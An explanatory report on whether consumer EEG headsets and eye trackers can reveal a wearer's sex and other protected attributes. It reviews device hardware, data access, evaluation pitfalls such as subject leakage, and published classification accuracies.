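# Inferring sex and other protected attributes from consumer EEG and eye-tracking data: evidence, harms, anonymisation and law

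## Brain and gaze signals from consumer devices, and the attributes at stake

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or around the ears. Eye tracking records gaze data, meaning where the eyes point, how they move and how wide the pupils are. Both techniques began in laboratories and clinics, but companies now build them into consumer headbands, headphones and virtual-reality headsets, mostly for meditation, sleep, games or concentration at work.

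EEG and eye-tracking recordings can contain more than the wearer meant to share. Researchers have linked patterns in both to sex and emotional state, and anyone who holds a recording could look for those patterns without asking the wearer. Evidence of these patterns does not show whether anyone can detect them reliably with cheap hardware, or whether anonymisation or privacy law would prevent this.

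### How EEG works

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, signal to one another by moving charged particles across their membranes. When many thousands of neighbouring cells do this in step, their currents add up to a voltage that an electrode on the scalp can detect, usually some tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). The Epoc X, a consumer headset, can register changes as small as about half a microvolt, or an eighth of a microvolt in its finer mode, according to Emotiv's *EPOC X* product page.

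Each EEG channel is the voltage difference between one electrode and a reference electrode, sampled over and over, typically between 128 and 512 times a second. Analysts then split this wavering line into frequency bands, much as an equaliser splits music into bass and treble. Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues (2026), in *BrainPhone*, a study of what a malicious app could learn from a headset, use the conventional five:

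| Band | Frequency (cycles per second) | Commonly associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.1–4 | Deep sleep |
| Theta | 4–8 | Imagination and memory |
| Alpha | 8–12 | Relaxation |
| Beta | 12–30 | Alertness |
| Gamma | 30–40 | Movement and mental activity |

The band boundaries vary slightly between sources, and the associations are loose. Even so, most consumer "focus" and "calm" scores, and many of the models used to infer something about the wearer, are based on the amount of energy in each band at each electrode.

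Electrode positions have standard names from the 10–20 system, a map of the head. Letters give the region (Fp for the forehead, F for frontal, T for temporal, P for parietal, O for occipital, at the back), and numbers give the side, odd for left and even for right. Fp1 is the left forehead, just above the eye. Each electrode mainly picks up activity from the area around it, so a forehead band misses most of the rhythm that the visual cortex produces at the back of the head.

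Electrodes also register any other voltage that reaches the skin. The eyeball carries a small standing charge, positive at the front, so a blink or a sideways glance shifts the voltage on the forehead. The heartbeat can also show up, but the muscles of the face and jaw interfere more. Speaking produces muscle signals that Mandal and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude larger than the brain's own, and frontal electrodes, which cheap headsets keep, pick them up most strongly. Makers use some of these signals. Emotiv's software, for example, recognises blinks, winks, frowns, smiles and clenched jaws.

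A model that guesses sex from "EEG" may thus rely partly on signals from the heart, eyes or muscles. The source of the signal need not matter to someone who only wants to infer sex, but it matters for any claim about male and female brains. It can also matter in law. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that some statutes cover only signals from the central nervous system, while others extend to the peripheral nerves.

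### How eye tracking works

Most eye trackers shine faint infrared light on the eye and film it with a small camera. Software finds the centre of the pupil and the light's reflections on the cornea, then uses their relative positions to work out where the eye is pointing. The user usually calibrates the system first by looking at a few known points.

When a person looks at a scene, their eyes rest on one spot for a few tenths of a second (a fixation), then jump to the next in a few hundredths of a second (a saccade). Software can use gaze directions to compute how long fixations last, how far and how fast saccades travel, and in what order a person looks at the parts of a picture. Eye trackers can also measure pupil size, which responds mainly to light, but also to mental effort and emotional arousal. Inferring arousal from pupil size therefore requires accounting for the brightness of the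 screen.

Gaze data show both how the eyes move, such as the speed of a saccade, and what the person chose to look at, which depends on what there was to see. A recording of someone browsing a shop may therefore reveal interests that a recording of the same person following a dot cannot.

### What is on sale

Consumer EEG devices differ most in how many electrodes they have and where these sit. The MindWave Mobile 2, at the bottom of the range, has a single electrode on the left forehead and a reference clipped to the ear. According to NeuroSky's *Personal Brain Insights* page, the headset gives apps the raw signal, blinks, and ready-made "attention" and "meditation" scores. Its raw output starts at 3 Hz, which cuts off most of the delta band. RobotShop's *NeuroSky MindWave Mobile 2 EEG Sensor Starter Kit* page has listed it at $129.99.

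Headbands typically have one to four channels around the forehead and temples, according to a market review by Kosnacova, Horvath and colleagues (2026), *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*. The best-known brand is Muse. The review lists seven sensors for the Muse S Athena, but Muse's specifications show that only four of them measure brain signals, two on the forehead and two behind the ears. The other three serve as reference and ground. The band also measures pulse, movement and blood oxygenation at the front of the brain.

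The Epoc X has 14 channels spread from the forehead to the back of the head, with felt pads that the wearer soaks in saline. *Emotiv Epoc X Price* (Duran, 2026), a guide on the maker's site, lists it at $1,199, up from $999 on an older product page, and compares that with $20,000 to $100,000 or more for a traditional laboratory system. Researchers buy it more than meditators do, which is one reason it appears so often in studies of "consumer" EEG.

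Headphones are the newest form, and the one people are most likely to wear all day. The Boston company Neurable launched the Neurable One in October 2026 with 12 sensors woven into the ear pads (Leong, 2026, *Neurable Launches $499 AI Headphones That Read Brain Waves*). It replaces the MW75 Neuro LT, which the company no longer makes, according to Neurable's *Real-Time Insights For Everyday Brain Health* page. Twelve sensors around the ears are not equivalent to 12 across the scalp. Kosnacova and colleagues note that ear EEG has a lower amplitude than scalp EEG and covers only a small part of the head, and that with earbuds, jaw movement can deform the ear canal and disturb the signal.

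| Device | EEG channels | Where they sit | Price in US dollars | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWave Mobile 2 | 1 | Left forehead | 129.99 (older listing) | RobotShop |
| Muse 2 | 4 | Forehead and behind the ears | from 249.99 (November 2026) | Muse |
| Muse S Athena | 4 | Forehead and behind the ears | from 474.99 (November 2026) | Muse |
| Neurable One | 12 | Around the ears | 499 (October 2026) | Leong |
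| Epoc X | 14 | Across the scalp | 1,199 (2026) | Duran |

Eye trackers reach consumers mainly inside virtual- and mixed-reality headsets, such as Apple's Vision Pro and Sony's PlayStation VR2. These headsets use gaze to let wearers select things by looking at them, or to draw sharply only the part of the image they are looking at. Some hardware combines EEG with eye tracking. Galea, a research device from OpenBCI, puts ten EEG electrodes into a virtual-reality headset and can add eye tracking along with sensors for muscle activity, pulse and sweat.

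### From the sensor to the cloud

Electronics in an EEG headset amplify the voltage, turn it into numbers and filter it. Bluetooth carries the numbers to a phone or computer, where an app computes scores and draws graphs. Many companion apps then upload the data to the company's servers for further analysis. At each stage, someone may have access to the full signal or only to something computed from it. A developer can learn little about the wearer from a "focus" score of 72, but can search the raw signal for anything the electrodes picked up.

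A phone app needs permission to use the microphone, and an on-screen indicator shows when it is recording. Mandal and colleagues report that once an EEG headset is paired, an app typically receives continuous brain data with no further prompt and no such indicator. The app does need the ordinary Bluetooth permission, and Emotiv releases the raw stream only to apps whose developer licence includes it. But NeuroSky's software relays raw samples to any program on the same machine that connects to it, and a web page can read some headsets through the browser after the user consents once to pairing. This account is based partly on vendors' current documentation and partly on audits of app stores for brain-reading devices. One of those audits dates from 2014, so individual stores may have tightened their rules since.

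A wearer would be unlikely to notice a headset transmitting EEG data, because the volume is small. A 14-channel headset recording 128 16-bit samples a second per channel produces about 3.5 kilobytes a second, or 13 megabytes an hour, roughly a tenth of uncompressed speech audio. A four-channel headset with the same sampling rate and sample size produces less than 4 megabytes an hour.

Once data reach a company's servers, the wearer depends on the company's policy to protect them. Neurable processes data from the Neurable One in its own cloud, keeps them for up to 18 months and deletes them on request, according to IT之家's *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. Owners can also export their frequency-band data as a spreadsheet file and use them in their own AI projects, where the company's rules no longer apply. Davis Wright Tremaine cite a 2024 survey by the Neurorights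 Foundation, an advocacy group, which found that 29 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies appeared to allow access to users' neural data without meaningful restriction, and that 60 per cent told customers nothing specific about how they handled such data. The survey covered what the companies' policies permit, so it does not show what the companies do.

The device maker, the developer of any connected app and whoever runs the servers may therefore be able to read a recording. Employers and insurers can ask for the data, and a court can order its disclosure. The data can also be stolen. Mandal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a nearby attacker intercepted the wireless data stream from a home headset.

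Access to gaze data is often more tightly restricted. Apple designed the Vision Pro so that apps receive the item the wearer selects but not where they looked beforehand. Meta's Quest Pro, now discontinued, let apps read gaze direction only after the wearer had granted permission. Such a permission covers gaze data as a whole, so a wearer who grants it to let a game respond to a glance also gives the game data that could be used for other inferences.

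### Sex, gender and protected attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment, such as sex, race, disability or sexual orientation. Attribute inference means using other data about a person to estimate a characteristic they have not disclosed. Usually, a developer collects recordings from people whose attribute is known, trains a model to tell the groups apart, and applies it to a recording from someone who has not disclosed the attribute.

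Sex is the natural test case, because almost every dataset records it and the two groups are large. Health is also at stake, and companies openly seek to infer it. Neurable plans to use everyday devices to detect Alzheimer's disease or ADHD before wearers know they have the condition, according to Engadget's *Neurable's brainwave-tracking Master & Dynamic headphones*.

Sex and gender are different, though many papers use the words interchangeably. Here, sex means the male or female label in a dataset against which a model is judged, and gender means what people report about themselves, including their gender identity. Most EEG and eye-tracking datasets have a single field with two values, often without explaining whether it came from a medical file, an experimenter or the participant. Mandal and colleagues are clearer than most, stating that their 20 participants reported their own gender,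 8 as female and 12 as male. Their model identified the wearer's gender with about 95% accuracy, but it was tested on people whose recordings were also used to train it, so the result does not show how well the method would work on people it was not trained on.

A model with only two sex labels assigns one of them to everyone, including people whom neither describes. It cannot detect that someone is transgender or non-binary, and even if it correctly predicts the sex recorded in a person's medical file, that prediction may not match their gender.

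The claim that consumer EEG and gaze data offer a practical route to protected attributes rests on five premises:

1. The signal is there. Brain activity or eye movements differ enough between groups for a model to classify people who were absent from its training data.
2. Cheap devices capture it. The difference survives a handful of electrodes or a small built-in camera, poor contact and a wearer who moves about.
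3. It tells someone something new. The holder of the recording did not already know the attribute from a name, a voice or an account profile.
4. The result does harm. Somebody acts on the inference, or exposes it, in a way that leaves the person worse off.
5. Existing protections do not stop it. The inference remains possible after the removal of names and other technical safeguards, and the law does not effectively prevent it.

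The premises can fail separately. A company learns nothing new from even an excellent sex classifier if its sign-up form already asks for sex. A poor classifier can still do damage if an employer or advertiser believes its results, because misclassified people also bear the consequences.

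## Inferring a stranger's sex versus recognising a known person

The first premise, that the data contain a signal of sex, needs to be tested on people who were absent from the model's training data. Many published accuracies come from an easier test in which everyone also supplied training data, so a model can do well by recognising individuals rather than inferring their sex.

### Three tasks

Suppose a company holds recordings from a group of customers. It knows who made each one, and what sex each customer gave at registration. A new recording then arrives without a name. The company might attempt any of the following:

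- Re-identification: the new recording comes from one of the customers, and the company works out which one. With 20 customers, guessing succeeds 5% of the time.
- Lookup: the company re-identifies the customer, then reads that person's sex from the file.
- Attribute inference: the new recording comes from a stranger, so there is no file to read. The company has to rely on whatever the recording has in common with those of other women or other men.

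Only attribute inference depends on a difference between the sexes. Re-identification needs signals that differ from person to person and stay fairly constant within each person. Looking up a person's sex after re-identifying them also requires a file that records it, and the same method would work equally well for any other recorded detail, such as a birthday.

### How recognition can pass for inference

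EEG datasets usually contain few people and a lot of signal from each. Researchers cut each recording into short segments, often a second or two long, and train a model on those. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many studies, researchers assign the segments at random to the training set or the test set. One person's segments then end up in both sets, a problem called subject leakage, which inflates the measured accuracy. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, calls such a split "subject-dependent"; other papers call it "record-wise". A subject-disjoint test keeps all of a person's segments in the same set.

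Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with four imaginary people and one measurement, walking speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second. Two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and a model that has to diagnose someone new is right about half the time. If each person walks ten times and the model trains on nine of those walks, it can match the tenth to the person who took it. It can then label a walk at 0.4 metres per second as healthy, because the only person in the group who walks at that speed is healthy. Accuracy rises to 100%, although speed is still a poor guide to whether someone new has the disease.

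One way to detect this is to shuffle the diagnoses between people, while giving all of one person's recordings the same label. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) did this in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. Shuffling broke the link between the recordings and the disease, so a valid test should have given an AUC of 0.5. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person.) With voice recordings from 22 smartphone users and a record-wise split, the shuffled labels gave an AUC of about 0.95 and the true labels did no better, which showed that the model was mostly recognising voices. The shuffled-label AUC fell as the group grew to 42 and then 240 people, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

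Movement data show the same effect. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on a record-wise split identified the participants without error.

The cleanest comparison for EEG is in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026), which kept the features and the classifier fixed and changed only the split. The data came from 121 children, half with ADHD, and 149 adults, two thirds with Parkinson's disease. Two other papers report similar drops. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses a worked example with 30 subjects and EEG-like data. *EEG-Based Classification of Hypnotic Susceptibility Using Two-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) uses real EEG, and its figures below are for electrodes at the back of the head.

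| Study | Label | Same people in training and test | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggul | ADHD | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's disease | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| *Model validation in machine learning* | Two classes, EEG-like data | 97.0% | 71.0% |
| *EEG-Based Classification of Hypnotic Susceptibility Using Two-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* | Hypnotic susceptibility | 72.1% | 45.3% |

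Aggul's percentages are balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the accuracies for each class; the others are plain accuracies. The difference matters when the groups are unequal in size. In *Personality cannot be predicted from the power of resting state EEG* (2014), 209 of the 309 participants were women. A model that always predicted "female" would have a plain accuracy of 67.6% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it would classify every woman correctly and every man incorrectly.

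The same problem occurs in Aggul's Parkinson's data, where always answering "Parkinson's" would be right for 67% of the participants. The classifier's plain accuracy on unseen people was 68%, only one percentage point above that baseline, and its balanced accuracy was 56%.

Leakage probably explains one of the highest published accuracies for inferring sex from EEG. Wang and Hu (2019), in *A hybrid model for EEG-based gender recognition*, reported 99.82% accuracy with 13 men and 15 women. They cut five minutes of resting EEG from each person into one-second segments, 8,400 in all, and drew their training and test sets from these at random. They describe the testing procedure loosely in places, but most likely every participant had segments in both sets. *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, by contrast, trained its model on 1,000 adults and tested it on 308 others.

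### The BrainPhone figures

BrainPhone, which used the Epoc X, also tested its gender model on people whose recordings had helped to train it. Mandal and colleagues included eight female and eight male participants from their group of 20, and the model was 94.97% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate model identified the wearer from among all 20 participants with 90.89% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

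Both models classified individual EEG samples, which the headset records 128 times a second. Mandal and colleagues pooled everyone's samples and held out a fifth of them for testing. A test sample could therefore have near-copies in the training data, recorded less than a hundredth of a second before and after it. The same people appear in the training and test data by design, because the paper's imagined attacker trains one model on all of an app's users. This split is suitable for testing re-identification, but not for testing inference about strangers.

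How well would lookup alone have done? Suppose a model names the right person 90.9% of the time among the 16, and its errors fall evenly on the other 15. Seven of those 15 share the wearer's gender, so 7 in 15 of the wrong names still lead to the right answer:

0.909 + 0.091 × 7/15 ≈ 0.951

This is almost exactly the reported figure. Using all 20 participants instead of 16 also gives about 95%.

The calculation illustrates how the gender model could have worked, but does not prove that it did. The identity score came from a slightly larger group, and the errors may not have been evenly spread. If the model mostly confused women with other women, lookup would do better than 95%. The gender model may also have used a real difference between men and women, with or without identity. But a model that used no such difference could have scored just as well, so the result is not evidence that the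 difference exists. Shuffling the labels between participants, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did, would help to test this. If accuracy stayed near 95% with meaningless labels, recognition would be enough to explain it.

Mandal and colleagues also report a figure of 93.27% for gender from a listening task, but it refers to the gender of the recorded speaker the participants heard, not the wearer's.

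### NeuroPriv's two partitions

Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026), in *NeuroPriv*, measured what someone could infer from a compressed form of EEG, before testing a defence against it. They used recordings from 36 people, made at rest and during mental arithmetic, and reduced each stretch of signal to 17 numbers, such as the energy in each frequency band. They ran two sets of experiments, which divided the data into training and test sets differently. The balanced accuracies were as follows:

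| Target | Guessing | Main partition | Other partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.500 | 0.858 | 0.691 |
| Age group (three classes) | 0.333 | 0.789 | 0.322 |
| Identity | 0.028 | 0.692 | 0.718 |

The identity task is closed-set, so the answer is always one of the 36 enrolled people. A model cannot identify someone it has no examples of, so the same people must appear in the training and test data. Gomasta and colleagues do not describe how they split the data for sex or age, so it is unclear whether the same people appeared in both sets for those tasks too.

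Lookup can give the right sex or age group even when the model names the wrong person. For balanced accuracy, the share of wrong names that still give the right class averages (N − K) / (K(N − 1)) for N people in K classes, however many people are in each class. For 36 people, this is 0.486 for sex and 0.314 for age group. With identity accuracy at 0.692, lookup would score an estimated 0.842 for sex and 0.789 for age group. These estimates assume, as before, that wrong names are spread evenly across the other people and that the model recognises people in each class equally well.

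The classifier that reached 0.692 on identity was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Random forests scored 0.845 for sex and 0.789 for age, very close to the lookup prediction. Scores for the other two types of classifier that Gomasta and colleagues tried differ from the prediction by four to nine percentage points, some above and some below.

In the other partition, lookup would score about 0.86 for sex and 0.81 for age. The observed scores were far lower, and age was at chance. This is the expected pattern if the main partition mixed people and the other kept them apart for sex and age. If so, 0.691 better indicates how the method would perform on strangers. This is an inference from the scores, and only a description of the partitions could confirm it.

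### The identity trap

Two papers on the same stress dataset show how far a result can fall. In *From Theory to Application*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 18 graduate students in a classroom. They adapted LaBraM, an EEG foundation model (one pretrained on large amounts of EEG and reused for many tasks), to distinguish elevated from normal stress, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

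Wang and colleagues split the data by recording, so the same student's recordings could appear in both the training and test sets. The 0.90 was the best result from four random splits; the others gave 0.87, 0.87 and 0.67. Each test set had only two recordings with elevated stress, so a single recording could change the result greatly.

Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, retested the 17-person dataset using a subject-disjoint split. Three foundation models, including LaBraM, scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Simpler models did little better, scoring at most 0.55. The two papers used slightly different sets of recordings and different training settings, so the split may not explain the whole gap. But 14 of the 17 students had the same stress label in every recording. For those students, a model could get the label right just by recognising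 the person, as it could with sex.

Keeping people apart is necessary, but Lin and colleagues argue that it is not sufficient in a small group. They examined the embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a model compresses each recording) for three foundation models and four datasets. Differences between people accounted for 18% to 59% of the variation in the embeddings, while differences between the labels that the models were meant to detect accounted for at most 7%. Further training on the labels raised the share due to individual people in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* found that identity is also a major source of variance in simpler features, namely the energy of the frequency bands.

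In a small sample, some of these personal traits will correlate with the label by chance. Suppose a study recruits ten women and ten men, and most of the women are younger than most of the men. A model trained on 16 of them can learn signs of age and classify the remaining four correctly, because they come from the same unbalanced sample. The model may still fail on the next 20 people, even though the test was properly subject-disjoint.

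Researchers can break this link for a passing state by recording the same person both stressed and relaxed, but they cannot do this for a fixed trait. Lin and colleagues make this point about a dementia diagnosis, and it also applies to sex labels. Testing on a separately recruited group, especially one recorded elsewhere, would help, whereas more sessions with the same people would not. Independent evidence that the signal differs between the sexes would also help.

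A small study can also get a good result by luck. With 16 people, random guessing gets at least 12 right (75% accuracy) about 4% of the time. The risk grows when researchers try several models and report the best. Cutting the recordings into more segments helps very little, because segments from one person are not independent. Aggul had 15,014 segments from the 121 children, yet the 95% confidence interval for the best model's balanced accuracy on unseen children ran from 66% to 80%.

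### From group differences to accuracy

Many studies of sex and EEG report that some measurement is higher on average in women or in men, often with a convincing p-value, but do not train a classifier. Converting such a difference into an accuracy shows how much it would help someone guess a stranger's sex.

Let d be the gap between the two group means, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, the best rule is to guess a person's group by which side of the midpoint between the means they fall on. The midpoint is d/2 standard deviations from each mean, so the rule is correct for a share Φ(d/2) of each group, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

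| Gap between group means (d) | Accuracy, Φ(d/2) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 2.7 | 91% |
| 3.3 | 95% |

The rule is equally accurate in both groups, so this is also its balanced accuracy. A study with 500 women and 500 men would usually find a gap of 0.2 statistically significant, yet inferring sex from the measurement would be only four percentage points more accurate than a coin toss.

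Small differences can add up, however. If several measurements are independent within each sex, their combined d is the square root of the sum of their squared d values. Four measurements with d = 0.5 combine to give d = 1, or 69% accuracy, and 25 of them give d = 2.5, or 89%. The gain is normally smaller with real EEG measurements, because neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity. A weak single measurement therefore does not rule out a good classifier, but showing that one exists requires building it and testing it on new people.

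The conversion also helps check very large reported differences. At the left forehead electrode, Wang and Hu report an average fuzzy entropy (a measure of how irregular the signal is) of 0.37 ± 0.13 for women and 0.09 ± 0.06 for men. If the ± values are standard deviations between people, d is about 2.8, and this measurement alone would identify sex correctly 92% of the time. That accuracy would be remarkable in the general population, but the sample was 28 people from one laboratory, so the difference may reflect who took part or how the electrodes sat.

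### When lookup is still a privacy harm

Lookup can expose someone even though it reveals nothing about how male and female brains differ. For example, a person might register with a meditation app under their own name, state their sex, and then use the same headset under a pseudonym in a game. Anyone who holds both sets of data and can match the recordings learns the player's sex and whatever else is in the app's file, which could include facts that no brain signal would reveal, such as an address. An old file may list a sex that the person no longer uses, and so reveal that they are transgender.

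Recognition threatens only people whose labelled recordings someone already holds, and it has to work across different days and often different devices. Saeb and colleagues recommend that a model meant to be used on known people be trained on their earlier recordings and tested on later ones. BrainPhone does not meet that standard, because each participant's recordings all came from a single day. The differences it found between wearers may partly reflect how the headset sat that day.

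Picking one person out of 20 is also much easier than picking one out of a million customers. A closed-set model cannot output "none of these", so if it receives a recording from someone who never enrolled, it returns the enrolled person with the most similar signal. The lookup then assigns that person's sex to the stranger.

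## How well EEG reveals the sex of unseen people

Published accuracies for inferring sex from the EEG of people who were not in the training data range from barely better than guessing to about 91%. The best-documented results come from laboratory or hospital equipment with at least 19 electrodes, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a headband with four.

### The first large test

The claim that brain rhythms reveal sex goes back to *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, which Michel van Putten, Sebastian Olbrich and Martijn Arns published in 2018. They used recordings from 1,308 healthy adults, aged 18 to 98, from six laboratories in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. All six laboratories used the same amplifiers and type of research cap, and the analysis used 24 of the cap's channels. The model was a convolutional neural network, which slides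 small filters across the data and learns which patterns to look for. They trained it on 1,000 of the people and tested it on the other 308.

For each person, the network classified 40 two-second segments of EEG recorded with the eyes closed, and the team averaged the 40 probabilities to predict the person's sex. The prediction was correct for 81% of the 308 people (95% confidence interval roughly 77% to 85%). Always answering "female" would have been correct for 51%. The team also assigned sexes to the test group at random 100,000 times, and the most accurate assignment was correct for 63%.

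The true accuracy could be a little lower than 81%. Networks with fewer layers or larger filters reached only 61% to 74%, and van Putten and colleagues don't mention comparing designs on a third group of people. If they picked the best design by its score on the 308 test subjects, that score is somewhat too high.

To find out what the network had learned, the team generated artificial signals that activated its filters most strongly. In the deeper layers, these signals were strongest in the beta band, here 12–25 cycles per second. The network could not have used faster activity, because the team had filtered it out. Women had slightly more power than men at all frequencies, most clearly in beta. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, reached 70% accuracy using only the beta power at each electrode. These results made beta power the leading explanation of how EEG reveals sex.

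### Beta power in a second group

Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Sex From EEG*, checked this explanation on 134 patients with depression, using 19-channel, ten-minute recordings from before and after four weeks of treatment. They measured relative beta power, which is beta power divided by total power in the delta, theta, alpha and beta bands. Women had higher average relative beta power than men at all 19 electrodes, both before and after treatment. The difference therefore also appeared in another laboratory's recordings and in people with a psychiatric illness.

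It was much less useful for inferring an individual's sex. The abstract gives an accuracy of nearly 77% for average beta power, but 93 of the 134 patients were women, so always answering "female" would have been right 69% of the time. The 77% also comes from the best cut-off, which the team found using the same patients. After treatment, the best cut-off gave 70%, about the same as always answering "female".

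The AUC is a fairer guide here because it does not depend on the sex ratio or the choice of cut-off. It was 0.72 before treatment and 0.74 after. For two normal distributions with the same spread, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is again the gap between the group means. These AUCs therefore correspond to gaps of 0.84 and 0.92, and to accuracies of about 66% and 68% in a group with equal numbers of women and men.

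Bučková and colleagues fitted a model to the beta power at each electrode separately, which ought to provide more information than the average. They used random groups of 40 women and 40 men. When scored on the same people it was fitted to, the model was 79% accurate before treatment and 83% after. Accuracy fell to 61% and 67% with leave-one-out testing, which fits the model to everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person in turn. With 19 measurements per person and only 79 people to learn from, the model had picked up many chance peculiarities of those people.

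### Spatial patterns, the heart and the skull

Hospital recordings gave a result close to the original one. In *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023) used adult recordings marked as normal from an archive of clinical EEGs from Temple University Hospital. They trained on 1,140 patients and tested on 142 others, of whom 57% were women. More than half had epilepsy, a mood disorder or headaches, and more than half took drugs that affect the EEG. The sex labels came from hospital records of 2002–2013, which presumably matched the patients' legal documents.

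The network was deliberately small, with about 6,400 adjustable parameters compared with nine million in the 2018 network. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, and a majority vote of 30 larger versions reached 81%. Jochmann and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training patients for choosing between versions of the trained network, so the agreement between their results and the 2018 figure also makes it less likely that the earlier figure was badly inflated.

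They then altered the recordings in various ways and trained the network afresh each time, to see which changes hurt its accuracy:

| Recordings | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw, 21 channels | 78% |
| Heart and eye signals removed | 74% |
| Cleaned, one frequency band at a time | 70–74% |
| Cleaned, with time points shuffled | 68% |
| Cleaned, with channels shifted in time against one another | 61% (not significant) |

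With raw recordings, the network relied most on the moments when the main spike of the heartbeat leaked into the EEG. But a version that received a single ordinary heart channel scored only 58%, not significantly better than always answering "female". Jochmann and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between the sexes arises as the heart's signal travels through the body to the scalp. The heart's signal cannot fully explain the network's accuracy, because removing heart and eye signals lowered it by only four percentage points, or about six of the 142 patients. In an example run on the cleaned data, the network misclassified 14 of the 81 women and 22 of the 61 men.

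The shuffling and shifting tests suggest that the network relied mainly on how voltage was spread over the scalp, and much less on how it rose and fell over time. At any instant, the voltages at the 21 electrodes form a map of the scalp. Shuffling the time points keeps each map intact but destroys the order of the maps, and with it every rhythm and waveform. The network could still infer sex from the shuffled data. Shifting each channel forwards or backwards by up to a fifth of a second keeps each electrode's rhythms, including its beta power, but voltages that occurred together no longer line up. This reduced accuracy to 61%, which was not significantly better than the 57% from always answering "female".

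The waveforms may still contain some information about sex. Balanced accuracy after the shift was also 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. A test with only 142 people could easily miss a weak effect.

These results fit poorly with beta power as the main explanation. Beta alone gave 71%, slightly less than the 74% from alpha, and none of the bands stood out. The time shift also preserves beta power at each electrode, so a network that relied on it should have kept working. But the 2018 participants were healthy and resting with their eyes closed, whereas the hospital recordings mixed rest, flashing lights and other procedures. That mixture, along with the medication, could obscure a difference in one band. Jochmann and colleagues also point out that their simple filters may miss rhythms whose frequency and location vary from person to person. Women may well have more beta power on average,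 as Bučková and colleagues found, but not every network necessarily uses it to infer sex.

Men and women could show different spatial patterns on the scalp even if their brain activity were the same, because brain tissue, skull and scalp all weaken and spread the signal on its way to the electrodes. Men have larger brains on average, and the ratio of grey to white matter varies with brain size. Jochmann and colleagues consider anatomy a likely cause, partly because it would affect all frequency bands to a similar extent, whereas they would expect a difference in brain activity to affect some bands more than others. Eye movements, muscles and habits of movement could also contribute, and electrodes may sit differently on a larger head.

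The success of these models is therefore not evidence that male and female brains work differently. But if anatomy is responsible, the recording will contain information about the wearer's sex whatever they are doing or thinking, even after heartbeats and blinks are filtered out.

### Why longer recordings help only a little

Jochmann and colleagues' network classified sex correctly in 73% of single four-second EEG segments. Taking a majority vote over 50 segments from each person raised accuracy only to 78%.

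If the segments were independent, voting would help far more. A majority of three independent verdicts, each with a 73% chance of being right, would be correct with probability

0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27 ≈ 0.82

and a majority of 50 would almost never be wrong. In practice, then, 50 segments from one person were worth less than three independent ones.

The segments are not independent because they all come from the same head. Voting corrects temporary errors, such as those from a blink or a brief loss of contact. It does not help when someone's scalp pattern resembles that of the other sex throughout the recording, because another minute of EEG will probably produce the same error. Recordings from several days might help a little more, since the electrode positions would vary slightly, but the skull would be the same.

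Segment length also seems to make little difference, since Jochmann and colleagues found no benefit from segments longer than four seconds. A company with months of recordings from one customer therefore has only a small advantage over a company with a few minutes. Recordings from many people are more valuable because they let a model learn what is typical of each sex.

Jochmann and colleagues noted that several studies had reported scores near 80%, and wondered whether overlap between the sexes prevented higher ones. More recent studies have reported higher scores.

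### Scores of about 91%

*Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 90.7% for a single network and 91.1% for several combined, using five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. The networks could infer sex from every frequency band, which agrees with Jochmann and colleagues. But the abstract does not identify the dataset or specify whether each person's recordings stayed within one part, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on unseen people.

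*NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, provides clearer evidence. It lets researchers compare models on 36 EEG tasks under the same conditions. The sex task uses about two minutes of resting EEG from each of 2,858 people, recorded through 129 channels. The recordings come from the Healthy Brain Network, a project on mental health and learning disorders in children and adolescents. According to *Sex regression*, Meta's documentation for this task, the test set is one complete release of the project's data, and nobody in it appears in the training data.

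Segal, Svechinsky and Fekete (2026) report a balanced accuracy of 0.911 on this task in *STST-JEPA*. All three work for brain.space, an EEG company whose name also appears on the benchmark's public leaderboard. They pretrained a 24-layer foundation model on 47,703 recording sessions from the company's own collection and the Healthy Brain Network, then trained its last layers to infer sex using the benchmark's training data.

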